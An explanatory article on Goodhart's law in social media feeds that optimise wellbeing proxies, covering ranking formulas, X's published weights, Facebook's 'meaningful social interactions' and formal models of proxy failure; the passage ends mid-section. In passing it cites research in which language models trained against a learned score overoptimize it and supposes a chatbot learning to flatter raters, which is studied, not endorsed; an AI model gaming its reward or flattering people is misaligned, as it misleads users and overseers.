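# Goodhart's law on platforms that optimize for wellbeing, meaning or time well spent

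## What platforms measure when they aim at wellbeing

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic becomes less informative once people use it as a target. It comes from monetary economics but now applies wherever organisations manage by numbers. Social media feeds are an unusually direct case, because the software that arranges them optimises for a numerical target every time someone opens the app. For most of these platforms' history, that target has been engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time that an item collects. Since about 2018, more companies have added measures intended to reflect users' wellbeing, such as whether a post was worth the user's time or brought friends closer. It is an open question whether such a measure still tracks wellbeing after engineers have trained a system to raise it. The answer depends a good deal on what the company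 measured and how strongly it optimised for that measure.

A platform's target is what the company says it wants to improve, such as its users' wellbeing. Its proxy is a quantity the company can measure and uses in place of the target.

### How a feed ranks items

Early recommender systems, the kind of software behind feeds, asked people what they liked. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion boards in the mid-1990s, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix began with star ratings. But according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, most people would not rate most things, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking.

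*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified account of the stages in a present-day feed. Moderation first removes items that break the rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining items, possibly billions of them, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for this user at this moment. A slower model scores each candidate, and a last pass reorders the top of the list so that it covers more than one subject.

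The scoring stage matters most here. For each item the model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and a formula called the value function adds the predictions up:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that user u takes the first action (say, a like) on item i, and w₁ is the weight the company has chosen for that action. Full formulas often contain hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

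X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to share it, and −234 for reporting the post. X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that the particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers therefore misread the weights when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

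An invented example shows how much the weights affect ranking. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.005% chance of a report. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.025 − 0.0117, or about 0.063. A more provocative post has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.01% of a report, so its score is 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0234, or about 0.147. The provocative post scores more than twice as high, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

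Any such figures need a date because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out about an earlier release. On X, the weight for a tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 by late September, if the log of releases that the commentator Mick keeps in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is right. The same arithmetic can use a predicted answer to a survey question in place of a predicted click or reply, and wellbeing measures usually enter a feed this way.

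### Four things "optimizes" can mean

A platform that "optimizes engagement" or "optimizes wellbeing" may be doing any of several things. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out of a day's discussion among researchers and staff from seven large platforms, distinguish four levels at which a metric can be an objective. Two of the levels depend on experiments, and one of these uses a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old system for comparison.

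| Level | What happens there | Typical metrics | What "optimizing wellbeing" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Executives set an aggregate figure for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | The firm tries to raise its users' average wellbeing score |
| Holdout goal | A team compares users who have its changes with a holdout, usually over 6 to 12 months | Difference in active users, views, quality | Users with the changes report feeling better than the holdout |
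| Launch test | An experiment of one or two weeks informs the decision to release a feature | Difference in clicks, views, quality | The firm releases only changes that keep survey answers up |
| Ranking weight | The value function scores every item for every user | Predicted click, predicted quality | Posts with a high predicted "worth your time" answer rise in the feed |

The levels can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on leaked documents and a later book, report that Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active overall. An engineer who saw only a short launch test would have dropped quality terms that the two-year comparison justified keeping.

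The same distinction applies to the claim that platforms maximize engagement, which is mostly true of their ranking weights but less true of the companies' overall goals. *Ranking by engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that companies want engagement as a means to retention, or people coming back. There is good evidence that ranking by engagement works. When Facebook and Instagram put some users on a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. The paper adds that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, so a company can aim for retention overall while rewarding its teams for engagement.

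Sometimes the quantity a ranking model predicts is nearly the same as the one the company tracks across its platform. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X had a new ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and he also posted a chart of "daily user active seconds" across the whole platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Both quantities are measured in seconds of user time. Wellbeing has no comparable unit, so a company may adopt it as a top-level goal while its value function still adds up predicted comments. Whether the ranking serves that goal then depends on how well comments stand in for wellbeing.

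### The substitutes for engagement

Companies looked for substitutes for engagement as a measure because they knew that people do not always approve of what they engage with. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they do not like the posts.

One remedy is to go back to asking users about individual items. In these item-level surveys, users say whether a post was worth their time, whether they would like to see more like it, or how many stars they would give a video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys in some way. Because platforms show the questions on only a tiny share of posts, engineers train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said, and the feed ranks posts by those predictions. One platform put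 the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is low, though a weak signal can still be useful across millions of posts.

A user-level survey asks about a person's experience or life as a whole, such as whether they are satisfied with the app, how they have felt this week, and whether they have people to turn to. These questions come much closer to wellbeing, but they are nearly useless as ranking weights because the answers aren't about any particular post. The answers also change little when the ranking does. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread across people) over one to six months. Companies therefore tend to rank by faster measures and use user-level surveys to check a change afterward.

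In 2018, Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted sum of comments, reactions, reshares and similar acts that it took to be meaningful. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls MSI an explicit proxy for wellbeing. MSI is still a measure of engagement, with new weights. A kind word under a friend's photograph and an insult under a news story are both comments, so only the weights or some further signal can make them count differently.

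Retention is the remaining candidate, and the one that best suits the business. The argument for it is that a misleading headline can attract people briefly, but they will not return for years to something that does them no good. However, they may return out of habit. Stray, Halevy and colleagues cite experiments in which people who took a break from social media, or set limits on future use, used it less afterwards, which suggests habit formation and trouble with self-control. If so, a count of daily users includes people who wish they were not there as well as people who are glad to be.

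### "Time well spent"

Much of the vocabulary platforms use for wellbeing came from a critic, Tristan Harris. In 2013, while working at Google, he circulated a slide deck asking colleagues to respect users' attention, and he went on to build a campaign called Time Well Spent. The campaign criticized apps for competing for people's time instead of competing on whether people were later glad they had spent it. In January 2018 Zuckerberg adopted the phrase, writing that a main aim for the year was to make time on Facebook time well spent. He announced the turn towards meaningful interactions the same month. Google presented "digital wellbeing" tools for Android that May, and Apple presented its Screen Time reports in June.

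The phrase "time well spent" spread without an agreed measure. Harris used it to mean a judgement people make on looking back. Stray and colleagues describe how a platform might measure that by showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. A timer that warns users after an hour, a one-tap question under a post, and a higher weight on comments are all different from this, but each could also be called "time well spent".

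### Which kind of wellbeing

"Wellbeing" also has several meanings. It can mean pleasant feeling, which researchers measure by asking how people feel now or felt today. It can mean life satisfaction, which is a person's judgment of their life as a whole; a standard questionnaire asks how far people agree that "The conditions of my life are excellent." It can also mean meaning or connection, which is whether a person's activities and relationships matter to them. An evening with a grieving friend may be unpleasant and leave life satisfaction unchanged, yet be the most meaningful of the month. Asking whether a video was entertaining may capture pleasant feeling, but it is very unlikely to capture the value of that evening. Stray and colleagues note that there is little agreement on a definition of wellbeing. They attribute part of the conflict in social media research to this disagreement,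 since studies use anything from self-esteem to civic engagement to represent wellbeing. The lack of a shared definition also means that a critic can always find a failure by choosing a kind of wellbeing the company never aimed at.

### Goodhart's law, and how to recognise a case of it

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England. British officials in the early 1970s had relied on what looked like a stable statistical relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and when they tried to steer by it the relation broke down. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The wording most people know is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes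 a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number itself, where the word otherwise means here the thing the number stands for.)

Clickbait is the standard online example of Goodhart's law. Clicks were a fairly good sign of interest when headlines described their articles. Once feeds rewarded clicks, publishers wrote headlines to attract them, and clicks became a much less reliable sign of interest. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and clickbait is an example of the kind in which people adapt to the measure.

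Strathern's sentence is easy to quote at any disappointing metric, so the charge needs a stricter test. Calling something a Goodhart failure requires evidence that

1. the proxy tracked the target before anyone optimized it;
2. the company then did optimize it, at a level one can name;
3. an independent measure of the target now lags behind the proxy, or falls.

We specify "independent" because a measure can't be used to check itself once a platform optimizes for it. If engineers train a feed to raise "worth your time" answers and the answers rise, that is weak evidence that users' lives have improved. A separate survey of the same users, compared with a holdout group, would be stronger evidence.

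Two other problems can produce the same bad result as Goodhart's law. The proxy may have been poor from the start, so optimization had no good relation to weaken. Or the proxy may have been good but the company overruled it, for example by rejecting a change that improved survey answers because it reduced daily visits. In that case the company didn't optimize for the survey, even if it publicly claimed to. The company needs a better question in the first case and different priorities in the second, and optimizing less hard would solve neither problem.

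A recent study of X shows how hard it is to tell the stories apart from outside. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with the users' stated values. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026) gives the main results. The accounts people chose to follow matched their values modestly (a correlation of 0.302), while the posts the algorithm amplified conflicted with them slightly (−0.150). Likes and reposts went mostly to agreeable posts. Replies, which went to disagreeable posts, made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's documentation lists their weight as up to 27 times that of a like.

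This looks like Goodhart's law, but replies may have been a poor proxy from the start, which would explain the figures at least as well. The researchers describe a runaway feedback loop, but they observed only one period, and nothing in the reported results suggests that replies ever tracked what users value. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 that the company had known about the angry replies and had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 when the post comes from a friend. He said this cut such content by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports his claim and its writer's impression that nothing had improved, but neither is a measurement. The change assumes that replying to a friend is a better sign of value than replying to a stranger, which is close to what Facebook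 assumed in 2018.

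## Four ways optimization separates a measure from wellbeing

A feed that favours posts likely to get replies from friends could fail its users in four ways. Replies may be only a rough sign that a post was worth seeing. Users may welcome some replies but find too many a chore. Friends may reply because they are already close, so that extra replies do not strengthen the friendship. People may also learn to write posts that draw replies but have no other merit. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call these the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, in that order.

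Their basic model has a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a metric, M. The regulator sets a threshold and admits only states of the world where M exceeds it. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. In a feed, the platform is the regulator, G is the target and M is the proxy. The states are the posts a user could see, and the threshold is the score a post needs to reach the top of the screen.

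### Regressional: a high score is partly luck

The simplest case is M = G + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve and is independent of G. Some posts get a very high predicted "worth your time" score because they are good, and others because the prediction was too high. A feed that strongly favors high scores therefore selects for both quality and prediction error.

The loss is easy to calculate if value and score are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average value rises in a straight line with the score. Suppose a user sees 20 posts out of 2,000 candidates, the top 1%. The scores of those posts average 2.67 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. If r is the correlation between score and value, then

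expected gain in value = r × 2.67 SD

A perfect score (r = 1) would produce the full gain of 2.67 SD. The gain is 0.53 SD with r = 0.2, which is about what one platform reported for its survey predictions, and 1.33 SD with r = 0.5.

These are gains in how people would answer the survey, and a post that someone calls worth their time today may mean nothing to them a month later. If we assume that the answer has a correlation of 0.3 with lasting value and that the errors at the two steps are independent, the correlations multiply, and the gain in lasting value is 0.2 × 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.16 SD.

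| Correlation of score with survey answer | Gain in survey answer | Gain in lasting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 0.5 | 1.33 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 1.0 | 2.67 SD | 0.80 SD |

The standard deviation here is across posts, so a gain of 0.16 SD means that the posts in the feed are slightly better than average. It does not mean that the user's life has improved by 0.16 of the standard deviation across people.

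The estimated 0.16 SD gain in lasting value depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that if A correlates with B and B correlates with C, A need not correlate with C. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, and so do well-coordinated people, yet very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. If the first two correlations are 0.2 and 0.3, they are by themselves compatible with a correlation between A and C anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.99. If the model's errors favour posts that stir people up, and people later regret the time they spent on those posts, the gain could be well below 0.16 SD or even negative.

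Under the simple model, though, the target never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to raise a learned score, derives how much each extra point of proxy is worth:

gain in target per point of proxy = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is always positive, so harder selection always brings some gain. At r = 0.2 the noise has 24 times the variance of the target and the fraction is 0.04. Someone who took the scores at face value would therefore expect 25 times the improvement that users get. (The guarantee depends on the shape of the noise: El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the target can fall when very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows.)

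The gain also survives some dependence between the error and the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the two be correlated and find that, as the threshold m rises, the expected target approaches

m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

where Cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. They require the target to vary more than the error does, and this guarantees that proxy and target start out positively correlated. The target then keeps rising with the threshold. Meanwhile the correlation between proxy and target among the surviving items goes to zero. They call this combination "benign" Goodhart.

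The benign case is easy to mistake for a serious one. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 across all posts shrinks to about 0.18 within the top 1%, and a correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.06. An analyst who looked only at the posts the feed had shown would conclude that the score was nearly worthless, even though it had worked as well as its overall correlation allowed. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can reliably infer how engagement and quality are related from the posts that survive a ranking based on both.

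Some people doubt that any of this should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the classification, argues that an imperfect measure was already imperfect before anyone selected on it, and that selection hasn't made it worse. The objection seems right for most practical purposes. If survey predictions yield only 0.16 SD of lasting value, the main problem is that they were a weak proxy from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant include the effect because any inexact metric will inevitably diverge from its goal at the top end.

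### Extremal: the relation changes outside the observed range

A proxy can be excellent wherever anyone has checked it and useless elsewhere. Take an invented curve for the wellbeing, W, that a person gets from exchanging c comments a week with friends:

W = c − c²/40

Suppose comments really have this effect, and nobody exchanges more than 10 a week when the company first studies them. Over that range, W rises from 0 to 7.5, and the line W = 0.42 + 0.75c is never off by more than 0.42 points. If users are spread evenly over the range, the correlation between comments and wellbeing is 0.996, which few real measures approach.

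The line is badly wrong beyond the observed range. Wellbeing peaks at 10 points when a person exchanges 20 comments a week, and it is back to zero at 40 comments, where the line predicts about 30 points. Suppose the company raises a typical user from 5 comments a week to 15, then to 25, then to 35. The first step adds 5 points of wellbeing, the second adds nothing, and the third takes 5 away. A careful experiment at the first step would have shown an improvement in wellbeing, but after all three steps the user is exactly as well off as at the start, with seven times as many comments to deal with.

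Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The comment example illustrates what they call model insufficiency, in which a single curve holds throughout but the company's approximation to it is too simple. In their similar machine-learning example, a designer leaves out the higher-order terms because they are small in the available data. The company's approximation omits the c²/40 term, which is a fortieth of a point at one comment a week but 40 points at forty comments a week.

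The other possibility is a change of regime, in which a different relation holds past some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. For comments, the boundary might be the point at which a user's friends have no more to say and further comments must come from strangers. Studying data from below the boundary would not reveal the relation above it.

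In the language-model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers trained models against a learned score and checked the results with a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality. The gold score similarly rose and then fell. Since a regressional effect with well-behaved noise can't produce a decline, the paper attributes it mainly to extremal effects. In the paper's example, a learned score may favour length without limit if longer answers are better throughout the training examples. The researchers had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

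Evidence from actual feeds is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that compared how far posts had spread with survey answers about whether they were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 percent, "good for the world" answers were less common than average and "bad for the world" answers were more common. An extremal effect would produce this pattern, but so would publishers learning to make bad posts spread, and a snapshot of posts that had already spread can't distinguish between the two explanations.

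### Causal: producing the sign without the thing

Sometimes a measure correlates with wellbeing everywhere, but a company can't improve wellbeing by changing the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

Comments and closeness could easily be related in this way. Friends who spend a lot of time together feel close, and they also comment on each other's photographs. Suppose time together causes both, has a correlation of 0.6 with each, and is the only connection between them. Comments and closeness then have a correlation of 0.36. If the company picks out the 1% of pairs who comment most, their closeness will be about 0.96 SD above average. If it uses prompts and notifications to bring an ordinary pair up to the same number of comments, their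 closeness will not change.

Comments in this example were at first a good enough proxy to identify close friends in the data, and the mistake was trying to increase them.

Manheim and Garrabrant draw a separate diagram for each place where a regulator, here the platform, might intervene. The platform could act on the shared cause of comments and closeness, for instance by helping friends arrange to meet. Both should then rise, but comments may become a worse guide to who is close. Once everybody meets often, the remaining differences in comments may mostly reflect who likes typing.

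In another diagram, closeness leads friends to look up each other's posts, and seeing the posts leads to comments. If the feed starts showing people all their acquaintances' posts, seeing a post no longer depends on closeness. Comments increase without any change in closeness, and a comment no longer distinguishes a close friend from a former colleague. The crudest intervention is to produce the metric directly, for example with a button that posts a ready-made "Congratulations!".

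A ranking system chooses among existing posts, and a measure that correlates with wellbeing is enough for that. Over weeks, though, the system also changes what people see and therefore what they do, so the company needs to know whether raising the measure causes wellbeing to improve. A measure that works well for picking tonight's posts can therefore fail as a target to raise over a year.

Companies have the same problem with retention, even though they can measure it precisely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms want to know which ranking weights most increase retention. Estimates from ordinary usage data are precise, but they are biased by unobserved differences between users and between sessions, and this bias is hard to remove. For example, someone who writes long comments may return every day because they already liked the site, and getting other people to write long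 comments would not make those people like it.

### Adversarial: others learn to produce the signal

Unlike the effects described so far, which can arise from a platform optimizing a measure on its own, an adversarial effect requires another party with its own aims, such as a publisher who wants traffic.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases by whether the platform's reward changes what the other party wants. In one case, the other party keeps its own aims and exploits a selection rule it knows about. They link this case to Campbell's law, named after a social scientist who studied how the use of indicators corrupts them. Facebook found something like this in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American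 users. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that already had high engagement. They could tell from the engagement figures which posts the feed would favour, so they didn't have to understand the audience.

In a cobra effect, by contrast, the reward itself gives people a new aim. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the agent's goal after the reward as the sum of its earlier goal and the regulator's metric. The agent then tries to raise the metric in a way the regulator had not considered.

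On a feed, people might get more comments by adding a line such as "comment with your star sign" to their posts. If hardly anyone did this before comments affected ranking, the company's historical data would contain almost no examples. An analyst could study those data for years and correctly find that interesting posts get more comments. The easy way to get comments would show up in the data only once people had a reason to use it. Anyone who reads the ranking weights X has published can get an idea of what to ask followers for.

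Causal and adversarial effects often occur together. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that questions will count towards the grade. Asking questions may never have caused the learning, and students now also have a reason to ask pointless ones. Questions stop being a good measure of learning, and the pointless ones make the lesson worse by wasting everyone's time.

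It is less clear whether a trained system can be the adversary. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space of possible behaviours is bound to include some that defeat the measure. A chatbot trained to win approving ratings might end up flattering people in this way. But training can also strengthen flattery simply because it scored well, without anything like plotting by the system, and then "extremal" or "causal" may describe the failure better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates its measure, and in 2022 it judged the models it studied too weak to do that. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the category is too broad, and the breadth seems to cause the most confusion when the possible adversary is a trained system.

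*Embedded Agency* also suggests that as optimization grows stronger, the effects appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. That order is plausible for a single system whose adversaries, if any, arise from its own search. But publishers on a platform study the feed from the first day, so they can start gaming it as soon as they learn what it rewards, well before comments reach unusual levels.

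### What repairs each effect

| Effect | Does more data of the same kind help? | What works better | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes, up to a ceiling that the survey question sets | A question closer to lasting value | A smaller gap remains |
| Extremal | Hardly | Small steps, with fresh measurements after each | The problem returns if the feed moves beyond the new range |
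| Causal | No | A randomized experiment | The repair lasts until people's behaviour changes |
| Adversarial | Only until people adapt | Watching for gaming and revising the measure | The problem returns after each revision |

More survey answers help most with the regressional effect. Raising the correlation between prediction and answer from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain in lasting value from 0.16 to 0.40 SD. Even perfect prediction gives only 0.80 SD, because the answers are only weakly correlated with lasting value. To get a larger gain, the company has to ask a different survey question.

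The company can also discount each score according to how noisy it is, as *Embedded Agency* recommends. If every score is equally noisy, this corrects the company's expectations but leaves the order of the posts unchanged. The order can change when some predictions are better than others, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the same survey model can perform differently on, say, cats and politics. Suppose a tenth of the variation in scores for political posts reflects real value, compared with half for cat posts. A political post that scores 3 points above average then has an expected value 0.3 points above average, while a cat post that scores 1 point above average has an expected value 0.5 points above average. Discounting the scores therefore moves the cat post ahead of the political post.

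With the extremal effect, data from more users in the old range makes the fitted line more precise but gives almost no information about what happens at 40 comments a week. In principle, a huge sample could detect the slight bend in the curve, but not a different relationship that begins outside that range. The company therefore has to limit how far it pushes users or collect new data as it goes. If it had pushed no one beyond 10 comments a week, the most it had observed, it would have forgone at most 2.5 points of wellbeing and avoided the decline.

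*Embedded Agency* describes a more formal kind of restraint, called quantilizing. The system picks at random from the top fraction f of a set of options whose average error is known to be below some level e. It then overestimates the value of its choices by at most e/f on average. If the average error is 0.05 points, that limit is 5 points when choosing from the top 1% and half a point when choosing from the top 10%. But the wider selection also improves the feed less. At r = 0.2, the top 10% of posts are 0.35 SD better than average, while the top 1% are 0.53 SD better. The method also needs a set of options that the company has good reason to trust, and it is not clear where a feed would get one after years of optimization.

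Taking new measurements works better than limiting optimization when a company can afford it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates, under simplifying assumptions, that periodically retraining the score on new human feedback improves the final result, though each extra round helps less. The calculation also implies that new feedback does not reduce the regressional part of the loss. If a feed keeps optimizing the score after the last round, it will again move outside the range the company has measured.

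Detecting a causal error takes an experiment, because ordinary data will keep showing the misleading correlation. The platform could prompt a random group of friends to comment more, leave a holdout group alone, and later ask both groups how close they feel. If the prompted group comments more but feels no closer than the holdout group, the extra comments didn't bring them closer. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms run fewer such tests than they would like because comparing ranking weights takes many large, long experiments, so they can test only a small share of the possible combinations.

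In a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that causal mistakes are harder to avoid than regressional or extremal ones. Even randomized trials do not fully settle what causes what unless they test every combination of the factors involved, and ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Keeping changes small is also a weaker safeguard against causal mistakes, because a company judges the size of its changes using the same mistaken understanding of cause and effect.

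Experiments can miss adversarial effects. When a platform tries a new ranking on 1% of viewers, publishers still get nearly all their traffic under the old one and have little reason to change what they post. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar limit in the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce the posts. A new wellbeing measure could therefore do well in a sound experiment and begin to fail after launch, when publishers have had time to study it.

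Retraining helps against gaming for a while. Once the company has examples of star-sign posts, it can train the model to score them lower, but publishers can then look for another easy way to get comments. *Building less-flawed metrics* recommends scheduled reviews for this reason. It also suggests keeping a metric secret or varying its weights at random. Both make gaming harder, but they also make the system seem somewhat less fair to the people it ranks.

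## Models of when an incomplete measure harms users

A measure can become a worse guide to wellbeing while the feed that uses it still improves, as in the benign case of the regressional effect. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of when further optimization would instead leave users worse off. The groups make different assumptions about what the measure leaves out, so their models predict harm under different conditions.

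### Attributes missing from the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can give an automated system a score that covers only some of them. The designer's utility, a number for how good the designer considers the world to be, increases with every attribute. But the attributes draw on a shared budget, so once it runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The system keeps changing the world to raise its score and eventually gets as close as possible to the maximum.

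The first proof shows that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed budget to raise its score.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which means that the set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity.)
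2. At least one attribute missing from the score can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, utility ends up at or below any given level, however low. This result covers every optimization method and every incomplete score that increases with the attributes it includes. The decline is also not guaranteed without the first condition, because a system can then maximize some incomplete score while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

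The paper's example is a content feed that has four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score, because diversity is costly to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. Utility is the sum of all four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space.

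In a simplified version, the two measured attributes are always equal to each other, and so are the two unmeasured ones:

| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Suppose the feed starts with all four attributes at 5, the best possible split. If the system moves the whole budget to the two measured attributes, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 and utility falls from 20 to 14.1. Most of the loss in utility comes near the end of this shift. Utility falls by about half a point while the proxy rises by its first 2 points, then by almost 2 points while the proxy rises by its last 0.14.

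Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their own example from a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and wellbeing and closer to the first row of the table. From that row, utility rises from 17.6 to 20 before it falls, so early tests would show an improvement, as with the extremal effect.

The utility here is the designer's and includes ad revenue. If users care only about the other three attributes, their total falls by more than half between the second row and the last, from 15 to 7.1.

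Adding measures only partly helps. With three of the four attributes in the score, utility ends at 17.3, and the fourth attribute still goes to zero. A platform that added wellbeing to its score could therefore still lose diversity if diversity competes with the attributes it measures.

In this example the loss stops at 14.1, because the square of a negative number also uses up budget, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources. With a different budget, there might be no loss. If the four attributes, instead of their squares, had to add up to at most 20, each point taken from wellbeing would add exactly one point of ad revenue, and utility would stay at 20. The original example produces harm because each further increase in an attribute uses more budget than the last. Going from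 1 to 2 uses 3 units, but going from 7 to 8 uses 15.

### Rare but very large errors

A score that covers everything that matters can also cause harm if it contains errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

An invented example shows why. Half of all posts have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. Each post's score is its value plus an independent random error, and the feed shows only posts whose score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of shown posts that have a value of 1, for three kinds of error with roughly similar spread.

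| Threshold | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% | 54% |

To pass a threshold of 20, a good post needs an error of at least 19 and a worthless post needs at least 20. On a bell curve, errors above 19 are hundreds of millions of times more common than errors above 20, so practically every post that passes is good. With the power law used here, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, errors above 19 are only 17% more common than errors above 20, so a post's value has little effect on whether it passes. With exponential errors the ratio is 2.7 at every threshold, so beyond a certain point raising the threshold further neither helps nor hurts.

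The power law looks best at the lowest threshold in the table, so a company that tested only at that threshold would have no warning of the decline. But the share of good posts never drops below 50%, which is the share in a random feed. As long as the error is independent of the value, hard optimization can erase the gains from ranking but can't make the feed worse than a random one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang then drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and construct a much worse case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are thickest where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls without limit. A feed would resemble this case if its score made its largest overestimates on the most harmful posts.

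The effect of stronger selection also depends on how common extremely valuable posts are. If they are more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores mostly belong to valuable posts, and the measure works better the more narrowly the platform selects. The correlation between the measure and the goal across all posts is therefore a poor guide to how narrowly a platform can safely select. For a goal with an upper limit and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule under which even a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. But when the goal also follows a power law, a platform can sometimes select far more narrowly before trouble starts. In one of their examples, the rule predicts trouble at about the top 1 in 256, but it begins at around the top 1 in 4 million.

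### A user whose preference moves

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender that changes the person it serves. Each item is just a number. The user starts with an original preference of 0.2, and seeing items pulls that preference towards them:

current preference = (α × original preference + sum of items seen) / (α + number of items seen)

A large α means the user's preference is hard to shift. After each item, the user states whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves in that direction by steps that shrink over time. The answers are sincere, but they reflect a preference that past recommendations have already shifted.

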